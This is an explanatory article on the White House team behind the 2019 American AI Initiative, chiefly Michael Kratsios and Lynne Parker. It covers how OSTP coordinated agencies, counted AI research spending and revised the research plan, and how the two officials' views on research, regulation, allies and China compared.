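# Michael Kratsios, Lynne Parker and the White House team behind the American AI Initiative

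## Who ran the American AI Initiative?

President Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative, the national strategy for artificial intelligence, on 11 February 2019 by signing the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019). The order was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI research and use through one strategy for the whole federal government. It set six objectives for the agencies: sustained investment in AI research and development; wider access to federal data, models and computing power; fewer barriers to using AI; technical standards that reflect American priorities; training for researchers and workers; and an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI against foreign rivals. A small group in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran the program. Michael Kratsios, who came to government from investment management, led the group, and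 Lynne Parker, a robotics professor, was its senior AI specialist.

### What OSTP and the chief technology officer can do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical advice. The founding act makes the office a source of "analysis and judgment" on major policies and programs, as Blevins (2023) summarizes it for Congress in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), OSTP also leads the coordination of science policy between agencies and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets, review federal research spending each year.

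None of this gives OSTP power over other agencies' staff or money. Agency heads get their powers from statute and their funds from Congress. The 2019 order's closing provisions preserved the legal authority of every agency and its head, preserved OMB's role in budget proposals, and made the order subject to the money Congress provides. Heads of research agencies had to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority, as appropriate" to their missions, and to budget an amount that fitted that priority, but they chose the amount. Later that year, the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) reported that some experts complained that the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body through which the White House coordinates science policy, had too little authority over the agencies. Some scientists wanted OSTP's director to have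 more say in the budget.

The office is also tiny. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the office's budget at about $8 million a year and its staff at 24 full-time positions in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026. These are recent figures, not 2019 ones. The staff counts include only people OSTP pays from its own appropriation, so they probably leave out people on loan from elsewhere, as Parker was.

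The US Chief Technology Officer (CTO) is an adviser inside OSTP, unlike a company's CTO, who usually has engineers to direct. The Senate confirms a nominee as one of the office's associate directors, and the CTO title comes with that post. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the National Transportation Safety Board, Federal Maritime Commission* (2023), the printed record of Kratsios's July 2019 confirmation hearing, includes two senators' descriptions of his work. Roger Wicker, the chairman, mentioned advising the president on AI, drones, self-driving vehicles, telecommunications and rural broadband. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, said the position involved setting technology priorities and "the associated research budget". This overstates the CTO's power, because a CTO could argue for a figure, but the president proposed the budget with OMB's help and Congress decided it.

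### Michael Kratsios

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics. In a 2025 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed a year as an analyst at Barclays and then jobs in the investment businesses of Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley financier. At Clarium Capital he rose from associate to chief compliance officer and then chief financial officer. From 2014 to 2017 he was a principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital.

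Kratsios joined the White House in 2017 as deputy assistant to the president and deputy CTO. Trump had appointed neither a CTO nor an OSTP director, so he had no superior in the office. Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* describes him as effectively the president's science adviser in this period. He may not have run the office alone. In February 2018 an administration official told E&E News that a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Ted Wackler and Rachael Leonard was in charge. Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist from the University of Oklahoma, filled the vacant post of OSTP director in January 2019. Senators of both parties had praised him at his hearing in August 2018, as Ambrose (2018) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

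By then the order was a month away, and Kratsios kept the technology portfolio. He was not yet CTO when Trump signed it. The Senate confirmed him unanimously on 1 August 2019, according to ITIF's *Michael Kratsios*, a profile by a Washington technology think tank, so for nearly the first six months of the initiative he led it as a deputy assistant to the president. (Physics World has him as CTO from 2017, but his own list of jobs has him as deputy until 2019.)

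In July 2020 Trump also made him acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Kratsios remained CTO and was still signing reports under that title in November. At the Pentagon he had the kind of authority that OSTP lacks. By his own account he oversaw a research budget of $60 billion, and the Benton Institute's *President Trump Nominates Michael Kratsios to be Director* lists among his responsibilities the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the military's more speculative research. His two jobs gave him overlapping roles on the Select Committee on AI, the group of senior research officials through which the White House coordinated the initiative. The National Science and Technology Council's charter for the committee makes the under secretary a member and the director of DARPA a co-chair. On paper, Kratsios chaired the committee for OSTP, held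 one of the Pentagon's seats, and supervised one of his two fellow chairs.

Kratsios left government in January 2021 and spent the next four years as a managing director of Scale AI. Trump chose him in December 2024 to direct the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him for a second time on 25 March 2025, by 74 votes to 25. He was still director when the House Science Committee called him to testify in July 2026.

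Critics have noted more than once that Kratsios has no degree in science or engineering. In early 2018, with the director's post empty, E&E News ran the headline "A poli-sci grad runs the show". Some experts objected to his later nomination as director, saying he lacked relevant experience; no president had previously nominated a director without a doctorate. His supporters pointed to his record. In *The Nomination of Michael Kratsios to be United States Chief Technology Officer*, a letter from the advocacy group Committee for Justice, Baker (2019) called him "supremely qualified" and cited more than six years of advising and managing technology investments. Kratsios told the Senate in 2025 that he had led OSTP's technology work for four years, run the Pentagon's research and worked at a large AI company. Physics World found the reception among scientists favorable, and an association of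 public universities welcomed both his selection and Parker's.

These answers show that Kratsios knew the office and how to get policy through it. Neither Baker nor Kratsios himself claimed that he had technical training. That gap seems to matter less for coordinating agencies, which was the job in 2019, than for serving as a president's chief source of scientific judgment, which he did by default in 2018 and has done by appointment since 2025. On AI, at least, he had a colleague with the technical training he lacked.

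### Lynne Parker

Parker had worked on AI for more than two decades before she came to the White House. Her 1994 doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented ALLIANCE, a distributed control design for teams of cooperating robots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Lynne Parker Biography* describes it as the world's first dissertation on multi-robot systems. She worked for several years as a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then joined the University of Tennessee in 2002, where she founded a laboratory for distributed intelligence and later served as interim dean of engineering. She also had experience with federal research funding as director of the National Science Foundation's division of information and intelligent systems.

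Parker joined OSTP in August 2018 as assistant director for artificial intelligence, on loan from the university, three months after the White House announced the Select Committee and six months before the order. Her promotion to deputy CTO is harder to date. The strategic plan of June 2019 lists her under the old title, and the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (November 2020) lists her under the new one.

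Trump's White House made Parker founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, the coordinating office that Congress had required by law, though some accounts credit Biden's. OSTP opened the office on 12 January 2021, eight days before the change of president. The White House announcement does not name Parker, which may be how the confusion began, but FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* named her as the office's leader at the time. ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a notice dated 16 January from a professional society's AI group, also reported that she "will serve as the Founding Director". Biden's OSTP then kept her on.

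Parker left the White House in 2022, after four years under two presidents. Kratsios had left in January 2021, so Parker carried the work into the next administration. In December 2024 Trump named her executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and counselor to OSTP's director. She returned in January 2025, also became the office's principal deputy director, and left again later that year, although at least one online biography still lists her in the job.

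### The agency officials and the other OSTP staff

The reports of the Select Committee carry lists of the people responsible, and these are the best evidence of who else took part. The committee had three chairs, one each from OSTP, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA. Below it a subcommittee on machine learning and AI handled operations. The two lists, from June 2019 and November 2020, give these names:

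| Role | June 2019 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Select Committee co-chairs | Michael Kratsios (White House), France Córdova (NSF), Steven Walker (DARPA) | Michael Kratsios (White House), Sethuraman Panchanathan (NSF), Victoria Coleman (DARPA) |
| Subcommittee co-chairs | Lynne Parker (OSTP), James Kurose (NSF), Charles Romine (NIST), Stephen Binkley (Energy) | Lynne Parker (OSTP), Erwin Gianchandani (NSF), Charles Romine (NIST), Stephen Binkley (Energy) |
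| Executive director of the NSTC | Chloé Kontos | Tracie Lattimore |

Droegemeier appears on both lists as chair of the NSTC, the parent body. Apart from Romine and Binkley on the subcommittee, only Kratsios and Parker represented their institution at the same level throughout.

The committee's first members also included Walter Copan of NIST, Michael Griffin of the Defense Department, Paul Dabbar of the Energy Department and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, according to Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* (2018). That article lists Peter Highnam as director of DARPA, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) confirms that Walker was the DARPA co-chair by that November.

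Few of the people on these lists worked for OSTP. Parker and Ross Gillfillan were the only OSTP staff among the 22 writers of the 2019 strategic plan, and Parker was the only one among the eight who wrote the cloud computing report. The rest worked for agencies such as NSF, NIST, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Faisal D'Souza, listed both times as the subcommittee's executive secretary, came from the office that coordinates federal computing research. The National AI Initiative Office later had its own staff, including Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who served under Biden and was a senior policy adviser for two years, according to AFCEA's *Tess DeBlanc-Knowles* (2024).

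### Who did what

Kratsios was the program's political head and public voice. He gave the speeches, led American delegations to meetings of the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and signed both the letter that opens the 2019 strategic plan and the one that presented the cloud computing report to the president. His one formal power came from the 2019 order, which let him and his fellow co-chairs of the Select Committee, Córdova and Walker, decide which agencies had to pursue the six objectives as "implementing agencies".

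Parker was more closely involved in the drafting and follow-up. She co-chaired the subcommittee that carried out the Select Committee's assignments, and she is the only OSTP official on both writing teams. In *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative*, a spring 2019 interview for the supercomputing conference SC19, she said she was working on policies to speed up AI innovation. With the order signed, she said, the office was concentrating on "making sure we deliver on all of the actions" in it. Her account fits the membership lists well, though neither she nor Kratsios seems to have explicitly described how they divided the work.

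Droegemeier's share is the hardest to make out. The order required him, as OSTP director, to receive the agencies' research spending plans, work with OMB on guidance for regulating AI, and help the national security adviser with the plan to protect American technology. It is unclear how much of this he did himself and how much he passed to Kratsios. Kratsios told the Senate in 2025 that he had "developed pioneering regulatory principles" for AI, but he was then a nominee making his case, and the order had made OMB's director responsible for the regulatory guidance. Credit for that guidance probably belongs to several people.

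The lists also do not show who covered for Kratsios at OSTP during his six months at the Pentagon, though Parker, as deputy CTO, is the obvious guess. They do not show who drafted the order either. OSTP's internal papers might, but the set of slides it released to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, contains little legible text beyond the order's six objectives and a chart of policy goals. OSTP withheld most of the other pages, and no staff names appear in the slides.

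## How did a small White House office coordinate the program across agencies?

### The 2018 summit and the Select Committee

On 10 May 2018, nine months before Trump signed the order, the White House held a summit on AI for American industry. More than 100 people attended, including senior officials, academics, heads of industrial research laboratories and executives whose companies were adopting AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) describes two rounds of group discussions. The first covered research, the workforce and regulation, and the second covered particular industries, including farming and finance.

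Kratsios announced the Select Committee on AI in the main speech. Federal agencies were spending billions of dollars a year on AI and related technologies, and OSTP argued that they would get more for the money if they coordinated. The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, consider partnerships with industry and universities, improve joint planning, and find ways to open federal data and computers to researchers. It had seats for the research chiefs, the National Security Council, the federal chief information officer's staff and OMB. OMB's seat probably mattered most, because OSTP needed OMB for anything involving budgets or regulation.

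In mid-2019 slides titled *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, Parker credited the summit with defining "key directions" of the later order, and the themes do match. But OSTP chartered the committee on the day of the summit, so that decision came before the discussions, and the administration had named machine learning as a research priority the summer before. The summit seems to have publicized an existing agenda as much as it shaped a new one.

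### What section 3 of the order did

Section 3 of the 2019 order made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating the initiative. It let the committee's co-chairs choose the implementing agencies from among those that do basic AI research, develop or use AI, award educational grants, or regulate AI or issue guidance on it.

That choice mattered because later sections attached duties to each kind of work. Listed agencies that funded research had to budget for AI and report their plans. Those that awarded educational grants had to treat AI as a priority in their fellowship and training programs. Those that regulated had to review their powers and send OMB a plan explaining how they would follow its guidance on regulating AI. The co-chairs could therefore place obligations on an agency, but section 3 gave them no way to enforce those obligations.

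### Three tiers

The Select Committee's members ran large organizations and rarely met. They held their second meeting on 30 November 2018, almost six months after their first. Two groups below the committee did most of the work.

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI predated the Trump administration. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, dates it to May 2016. The subcommittee carried out the Select Committee's assignments, maintained the national research plan, and worked on policy questions about testing, standards and education. In *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Parker described its members as senior leaders "with AI R&D budget authority". The people she met there could move funds within their own agencies, which partly made up for OSTP's lack of money.

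The third tier was the AI research interagency working group, which NITRD set up in 2018. NITRD is the program through which agencies coordinate computing research, and it has its own permanent support office. The working group brought together research managers and technical experts from 29 agencies and offices, including DARPA, the FBI and the patent office. They shared information about their programs, helped coordinate research and compiled the government's AI spending figures.

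A few people served at more than one level of the committee structure. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019) lists Parker as OSTP's representative on the NITRD subcommittee, which oversaw the working group. James Kurose of NSF co-chaired both that subcommittee and the machine learning subcommittee, and Charles Romine represented NIST on both. A request from the Select Committee could reach the technical staff through two or three people who already worked together. This probably helped an office as small as OSTP more than the formal structure did.

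### Who held each task

The White House divided the order's work as follows:

| Task | Who was responsible | Part played by OSTP or the Select Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | Heads of research agencies | OSTP's director received their plans, as did OMB's |
| Access to federal data and models | OMB, with each agency reviewing its own data | The committee helped look for barriers |
| Time on federal supercomputers | Heads of Defense, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Energy, NASA and NSF | None specified |
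| Report on cloud computing for research | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | The committee wrote it |
| Guidance on regulating AI | OMB's director | OSTP's director helped, as did two White House policy councils |
| Agency AI plans | Heads of regulatory agencies | None specified; the plans went to OMB |
| Plan for technical standards | Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST consulted the committee as needed |
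| Fellowships and training | Heads of agencies that award educational grants | The co-chairs received annual plans |
| Advice on AI education | Select Committee | The committee wrote it |
| Plan to protect US technology | National security adviser | OSTP's director helped |

The committee that OSTP co-chaired had two documents to write, and other officials were responsible for the rest of the initiative's tasks. By mid-2019, OMB's regulatory office was drafting guidance on AI regulation, and NIST had asked for public comments on standards and scheduled a workshop for 30 May to outline its plan. Parker presented both efforts as parts of a single initiative, though neither OMB nor NIST reported to OSTP. OSTP had even less control over the protection plan, because it went directly to the president and the order allowed all of it to be classified.

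This division made sense because NIST knew how to develop standards and OMB already oversaw regulation, so OSTP did not have to build its own expertise in either. But Kratsios and Parker had to answer publicly for the work even though others set its pace.

### What OSTP could do itself

OSTP could call people together, write documents with agency staff, publish them, and set research priorities jointly with OMB.

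Meetings sometimes led to concrete projects. In September 2019, the White House held a second summit, on the government's own use of AI, with more than 175 participants. The Department of Health and Human Services presented a pilot project there, and the General Services Administration later announced an effort to help other agencies use AI in reviewing regulations. By the White House's own account, the pilot led to that effort.

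OSTP influenced agencies more directly through the priorities memorandum, which it and OMB send to agency heads each year to guide their budget proposals. In August 2017 Kratsios and OMB's director, Mick Mulvaney, wrote the memorandum for fiscal 2019, which prioritized autonomous systems, machine learning and quantum computing. The 2019 order then tied the priority agencies gave AI in their budgets to these memoranda. This gave OSTP a say in budgets before agencies had settled them, but only with OMB's agreement.

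### An example: counting the money

Before 2019, the government had not published how much each agency spent on civilian AI research. Kratsios told the 2018 summit that federal spending on unclassified AI research had reached "billions" the year before, but he gave no breakdown.

The order required the heads of research agencies to report to OMB and OSTP twice a year through NITRD. After the president's budget request went to Congress, they had to explain how they planned to give AI priority. Within 90 days of Congress approving their funds, they had to name the programs concerned and estimate how much they would spend on each.

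The first step was to decide what counted as AI. The order's definition was little help because it is circular, beginning with "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". NITRD sorts computing research into budget categories, and AI cut across most of them. Its staff worked with the agencies to create a new category for research that is mainly about AI, such as machine learning, machine vision or chips designed for neural networks. Research that involved AI but had another main purpose stayed in its old category, and the agency reported the AI part separately. For example, a project on robots that use machine vision still counted as robotics.

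The National Science and Technology Council published the first results in September 2019. They covered the president's request for fiscal 2020, in millions of dollars:

| Agency | Mainly AI | AI within other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 245.6 | 242.0 | 487.6 |
| National Institutes of Health | 202.5 | 0.0 | 202.5 |
| Department of Energy | 108.0 | 54.4 | 162.4 |
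| Food and Drug Administration | 38.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 15.1 | 15.4 | 30.5 |
| NIST | 20.3 | 3.5 | 23.8 |
| All others | 24.4 | 3.8 | 28.2 |
| **Total** | **654.4** | **319.1** | **973.5** |

NSF accounted for half of the $973.5 million, and for about three quarters of the AI money in other categories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported no AI money in those other categories, although its request included $241.9 million for robotics and autonomous systems. It seems more likely that NIH applied the rules differently from NSF than that none of this work involved AI. If so, the total depends partly on how each agency counted its AI work.

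The count also left out the Defense Department and DARPA, whose figures were not public. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* put the Pentagon's planned spending on AI and machine learning research at $4 billion for the same year, about four times the civilian total. Bloomberg Government also asked whether agencies were inflating their AI figures to improve their chances of funding. They had an incentive to do so, because the White House had announced that AI was a priority and then asked agencies to label their own work. NIH's figure of zero suggests that agencies could also undercount.

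According to the supplement, its AI figures were not comparable with those in any earlier report because both the method and the definition had changed. Federal News Network's report that the new total was nearly double what the government had spent three years earlier is therefore unreliable. According to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, the fiscal 2020 request is the baseline for tracking later spending.

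The supplement restates two earlier years for the "mainly AI" category, which allows a rough test of the White House's priorities. Between the 2019 estimate and the 2020 request, funding for all computing research in NITRD fell by 3.5 percent, while funding for the AI category rose by 1.6 percent. AI was the only category to grow at NSF, and it grew by about half at the Energy Department. At NIH it fell by 14 percent, almost exactly the cut Trump sought for the whole agency, even though the supplement mentions AI among NIH's higher priorities. Making AI a priority seems to have protected its funding at some agencies but made no visible difference at NIH, one of the largest.

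Kratsios called the count an "important mechanism" for seeing the government's total AI research spending. It did show OSTP roughly where the civilian money went, but the office still could not redirect that money.

### A second example: the 2019 research plan

All three tiers took part in updating the national AI research plan. The Obama administration had published the original plan, which had seven strategies, in 2016. In August 2018 the White House told the Select Committee to revise it, and the following month NITRD's support office asked the public for comments on the committee's behalf. Nearly 50 researchers, companies, professional societies and others replied. Agencies that fund or perform AI research made their own assessments.

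The Select Committee discussed a summary of the replies at its November meeting. It then instructed the two lower groups to draft the new plan and work out how to track its implementation, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018).

Nobody had asked to drop any of the seven strategies, so the drafters kept them all. Many replies called for closer work with the private sector, whose AI research was growing fast, and the drafters added an eighth strategy on public-private partnerships. They left most of the 2016 text in place and put the new material in shaded boxes above it. The cover letter is dated 21 June 2019.

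The revised plan made modest changes and was not binding. Kratsios wrote in his letter that it set an expectation for the government's research as a whole without defining "specific research agendas" for agencies. This probably made it easier for OSTP to get agreement from the agencies, which had helped write the plan and remained free to make their own choices.

### The 2020 act and the new office

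A later president could have revoked the 2019 order, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 put much of the program into statute. The act, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, made OSTP responsible for coordinating a national AI initiative and required it to set up the National AI Initiative Office. It also directed NSF to support AI research and education and to create a task force on shared computing for researchers. It directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and the Commerce Department to appoint an advisory committee.

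The White House said the act had "codified into law" the initiative's five lines of effort: research investment, data and computing, technical standards, the workforce, and work with allies. That list omits reducing barriers to the use of AI and protecting American technology from rivals, which were two of the order's six objectives. OMB had addressed regulation in a memorandum.

Under Parker, the office became the central point for coordinating AI research and policy across the government and for dealing with universities and companies. Parker had already been doing much of this work as co-chair of the subcommittee. The office's legal basis helped its work continue when Biden took office. The act made OSTP responsible for supporting the interagency and advisory committees, and it required consistent reporting of AI research spending. The fiscal 2022 count of that spending was the first to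 include the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-based centers that NSF leads.

The office continued after Parker left in 2022. The title of the spending supplement for the fiscal 2025 budget named both the office and NITRD, and in September 2025 GAO listed the office among ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. GAO compiled the list from laws, orders, charters and websites. OSTP declined to meet GAO's auditors but sent written comments, so the listing is good evidence that the office still existed in law but weaker evidence of how active it was. GAO also reported that OSTP's director now co-chaired the Select Committee with an official from Commerce, NSF or Energy, in yearly rotation, and that DARPA no longer held a chair.

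By then the White House was also using other channels. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a council of agencies' chief AI officers the "primary venue" for coordinating the government's adoption of AI, although MeriTalk could find no current information on the council's status or members. The method of 2018 was still in use on a much larger scale. OSTP had led the drafting of the action plan, with more than 10,000 public comments to consider, and in April 2025 NSF had announced a request for comments on another research plan.

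In January 2026 the House Science Committee was considering whether to renew the 2020 act. Its briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes coordination of the initiative as OSTP's job and, in that passage, does not mention a separate office. Other powerful officials were also involved in AI policy. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a deepening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the administration's response to AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

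## What did Kratsios and Parker say they wanted?

In describing the American AI Initiative, Kratsios and Parker both said that the United States should stay ahead in AI and that the technology should reflect American values. Kratsios made this case in WIRED on the day Trump signed the order. The extract in the White House's *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI* (2019) begins with a federal commission that studied automation in the 1960s, and argues that the government had to act if AI was to cause "excitement, rather than uncertainty".

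Parker gave the fullest list of aims. The slides for Parker's briefing of 27 March 2019 end with seven "key messages", which come to this:

1. The administration must give priority to funding AI research, and already does.
2. The country needs the infrastructure for complete AI systems sooner.
3. Regulation must support innovation while preserving civil liberties, privacy and American values.
4. The country must deal with AI's effects on the workforce, for the sake of its economy and its security.
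5. The military and security agencies must adopt AI faster and use it responsibly.
6. The government should use AI to improve its own services.
7. The United States must work with like-minded countries.

Few people in Washington would have opposed any of these goals. The arguments came later, mostly about regulation, foreign partners, and whether AI systems might themselves be dangerous, a subject the list hardly covers.

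### Research

On 10 September 2019 Kratsios said that the country had to do everything in its power to keep its lead in "the AI race". Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, quoted him four months later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (CNAS, *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event*, 2020).

Kratsios and Parker wanted the government to pay for long-term basic research but not to direct the AI race. Parker's slides quote Kratsios on America's "free market approach to scientific discovery", and in a joint letter of February 2020 the two rejected "top-down government policies". Parker was reluctant to say how much the government should spend. When CNAS proposed $25 billion a year, she replied that the 2019 count had only just given the government a baseline. She thought $200 billion, which some people had suggested, was probably too much,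 and that the right figure was above $2 billion.

Parker was clearer about the kind of research she wanted. When the moderator asked her to name America's greatest weakness in AI, she said it had less data than China. Deep neural networks learn by finding patterns in huge numbers of examples, but a small child who has seen a few drawings of a fish can recognize a real one. Parker wanted federal research into methods that need as few examples as the child does. She said a breakthrough could remove China's advantage "almost overnight". Until then, she wanted to open more federal data to researchers through secure stores and to develop federated learning, which trains a model on data from several owners while keeping each owner's data hidden from everyone else.

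The next few years brought the opposite of the breakthrough Parker had hoped for. The large language models behind ChatGPT learned from far more data than earlier systems. But she had said that nobody could predict the timing, and the research was a sensible hedge.

Kratsios still talked about research in 2025, but it was a smaller part of his program. In *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), an interview transcript from CSIS, another Washington think tank, he traced that July's AI Action Plan back to the 2019 order. He called research leadership the main thrust of the first strategy. The new plan had three pillars (innovation, infrastructure and exports), and research was one part of the innovation pillar.

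By October 2026, Kratsios was questioning how the country pays for science. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, summarizes a New York Times interview in which Kratsios argued that science is slowing down and that the private sector should play a bigger part. Donovan doubts the slowdown, but his better objection is that if science has slowed, it did so while companies were paying for more of it. Private sources already supply three of every four dollars that the country spends on research and development, and businesses fund a third of its basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000. This is a good argument against Kratsios's remedy for science in general, but it has less force for AI, which Donovan names as a field where early research suits companies' interests.

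### Workers

Parker's slides listed lost jobs and a mismatch between people's skills and the available work among the possible downsides of AI. Her answer was training, plus research at NSF on how people and machines can work together.

Kratsios was still calling for training in July 2025, but now to address a shortage of electricians. The head of a company helping to build Stargate, a giant data center project in Texas, had told him that it was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. Kratsios also said that AI would help small businesses that struggle to hire, and he praised Trump's order on AI education in schools. He had been asked what AI would mean for people's jobs, and he discussed the jobs it would create or make easier but not the ones it might eliminate.

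### Regulation

In 2018 Kratsios warned that barriers to innovation would make the future "move overseas". In January 2020, the week OMB published its draft guidance on regulating AI, Parker admitted that the Trump administration was "not big on adding new regulations". But she argued that without some common principles, states and cities would each write their own rules, and companies would face different requirements in each place. On this view, a little federal guidance would mean less regulation overall.

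OMB issued the final version in November 2020. It concerns AI outside the government, and it asks agencies to apply ten principles when they consider regulating it:

| Principle | What it asks of a regulator |
|---|---|
| Public trust in AI | Promote reliable and trustworthy uses |
| Public participation | Let the public comment on proposed rules |
| Scientific integrity and information quality | Rely on sound evidence and explain it openly |
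| Risk assessment and management | Decide which risks are acceptable, since no rule can remove them all |
| Benefits and costs | Compare the AI with whatever it would replace |
| Flexibility | Set goals for performance instead of fixing the technical design |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Ask whether the AI discriminates, and whether it reduces existing discrimination |
| Disclosure and transparency | Consider whether people should know that they are dealing with AI |
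| Safety and security | Encourage both from design through to operation |
| Interagency coordination | Work with other agencies that face the same question |

Parker said the hard part was finding an approach that would work for medical devices, drones and mortgage loans alike. Suppose a bank wants to use a model to decide who gets a mortgage. Its regulator would first check whether existing lending law already covers the problem. Under the principle on benefits and costs, the regulator would compare the model with the loan officers it replaces, who also make mistakes. Under the fairness principle, it would ask whether the model unlawfully turns down some groups, and whether it does so less often than the officers did. If a rule still seemed necessary, the flexibility principle would favor a limit on unfair outcomes over a ban on a particular technique. The regulator could also publish advice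 or do nothing. The guidance tends to favor these options, since it warns agencies against a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard.

Parker said that the proposal "actually has teeth", because agencies' AI rules would have to pass through OMB's regulatory office. The principles did constrain regulators, since OMB could hold up a rule that ignored them. But they placed no new requirements on a bank with a biased model until an agency wrote a rule.

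Parker's best-known remark on regulation dates from November 2021, when she was working for President Biden. She called the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, a good comprehensive approach "that the U.S. should consider" (Reilly, 2021). The article's headline, *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation*, is stronger than that quote. Reilly also reports that she called a vision like Europe's privacy law "a must", but that wording is his. Some of her reasons were old ones. She argued that a patchwork of rules does not help innovation, and that the right regulation can encourage it because people will not use technology they distrust.

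Kratsios took the opposite view of the European act in July 2025, calling it "particularly disappointing" and objecting that it treats AI as one thing to regulate across the whole economy. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI in medical diagnostics and transportation regulators to regulate it in cars, because those agencies know their fields. He also wanted Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and conceded that the White House could do little about them alone.

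In the late summer of 2026 he took the same approach to the G20. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* describes his "Carolina Principles", under which governments would apply existing law first and write new rules only for problems that are really new. OMB gave American agencies similar guidance in 2020. Reuters reported that China had signed up, though China had not confirmed it. At the same event, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged governments to set up safety testing.

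On most of this Kratsios and Parker differed only in emphasis. Both disliked a patchwork of state laws, and in 2020 Parker had also argued for treating driverless cars differently from medical devices. Both thought adoption depends on trust. They disagreed over whether a single comprehensive law was worth considering, but even this comparison is not quite fair, because Parker was discussing a draft on behalf of one president and Kratsios a finished law on behalf of another. In January 2020, under Trump, Parker had said that each nation must define its own approach. In 2021, under Biden, she said that democracies needed to define one together. It is hard to tell how much her own opinion had changed and how much she was reflecting the change of administration.

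His position is weakest on AI that doesn't belong to a single industry. The same general-purpose model can write software, advise patients and answer questions about viruses, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. Kratsios answered doubts about the regulators by saying that they have enough expertise and will get better. That addresses the worry about cars and medical devices, but not the lack of a regulator for general-purpose models.

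### Allies and China

The United States helped to write the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. An expert group drafted them between September 2018 and February 2019, and Kratsios spoke about them on 22 May 2019, according to the White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews*. The draft in Parker's slides has five principles for trustworthy AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
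- human-centered values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments follow, on matters such as research funding and worker training. Parker told CNAS that these had much in common with the American AI Initiative, so signing required little change in the administration's policy. The principles are also not binding.

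She did not expect countries to go much further together. They have different ideas about how much privacy is enough, she said, and no international body would get them all to regulate in the same way. She was also unenthusiastic about the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed. The administration supported its goals but thought the OECD was already ahead and had the staff and infrastructure.

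Kratsios has since become much blunter. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, in a speech that the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised as respectful but firm. The following February, Kratsios (2026) said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This does not strictly contradict his 2019 position, since he could accept voluntary principles and still refuse binding ones. But Parker had presented international talks as a way to learn from partners, while Kratsios now complained that too many of these talks kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

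His view of China has changed less. In September 2019 he said that authoritarian nations use AI to watch their people and limit free speech, and that this was not the American way. That November he repeated his warnings about Chinese technology at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. Parker made a similar point in 2021, when she hoped that techniques for using data without exposing it would help democracies compete with a country that collects far more of it.

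Kratsios seems to have learned the most from the campaign against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. He told CSIS that in the first term he had spent "far too much time" asking other governments to tear out Huawei's equipment. Although he thought Western equipment was better, they often refused because the United States could not offer a package that was easy to buy. He named this as the origin of the AI export program, under which the government promotes American chips, cloud services, models and applications as a bundle and its development banks help with the financing. This is his own account, given years later, but it explains the program's design well.

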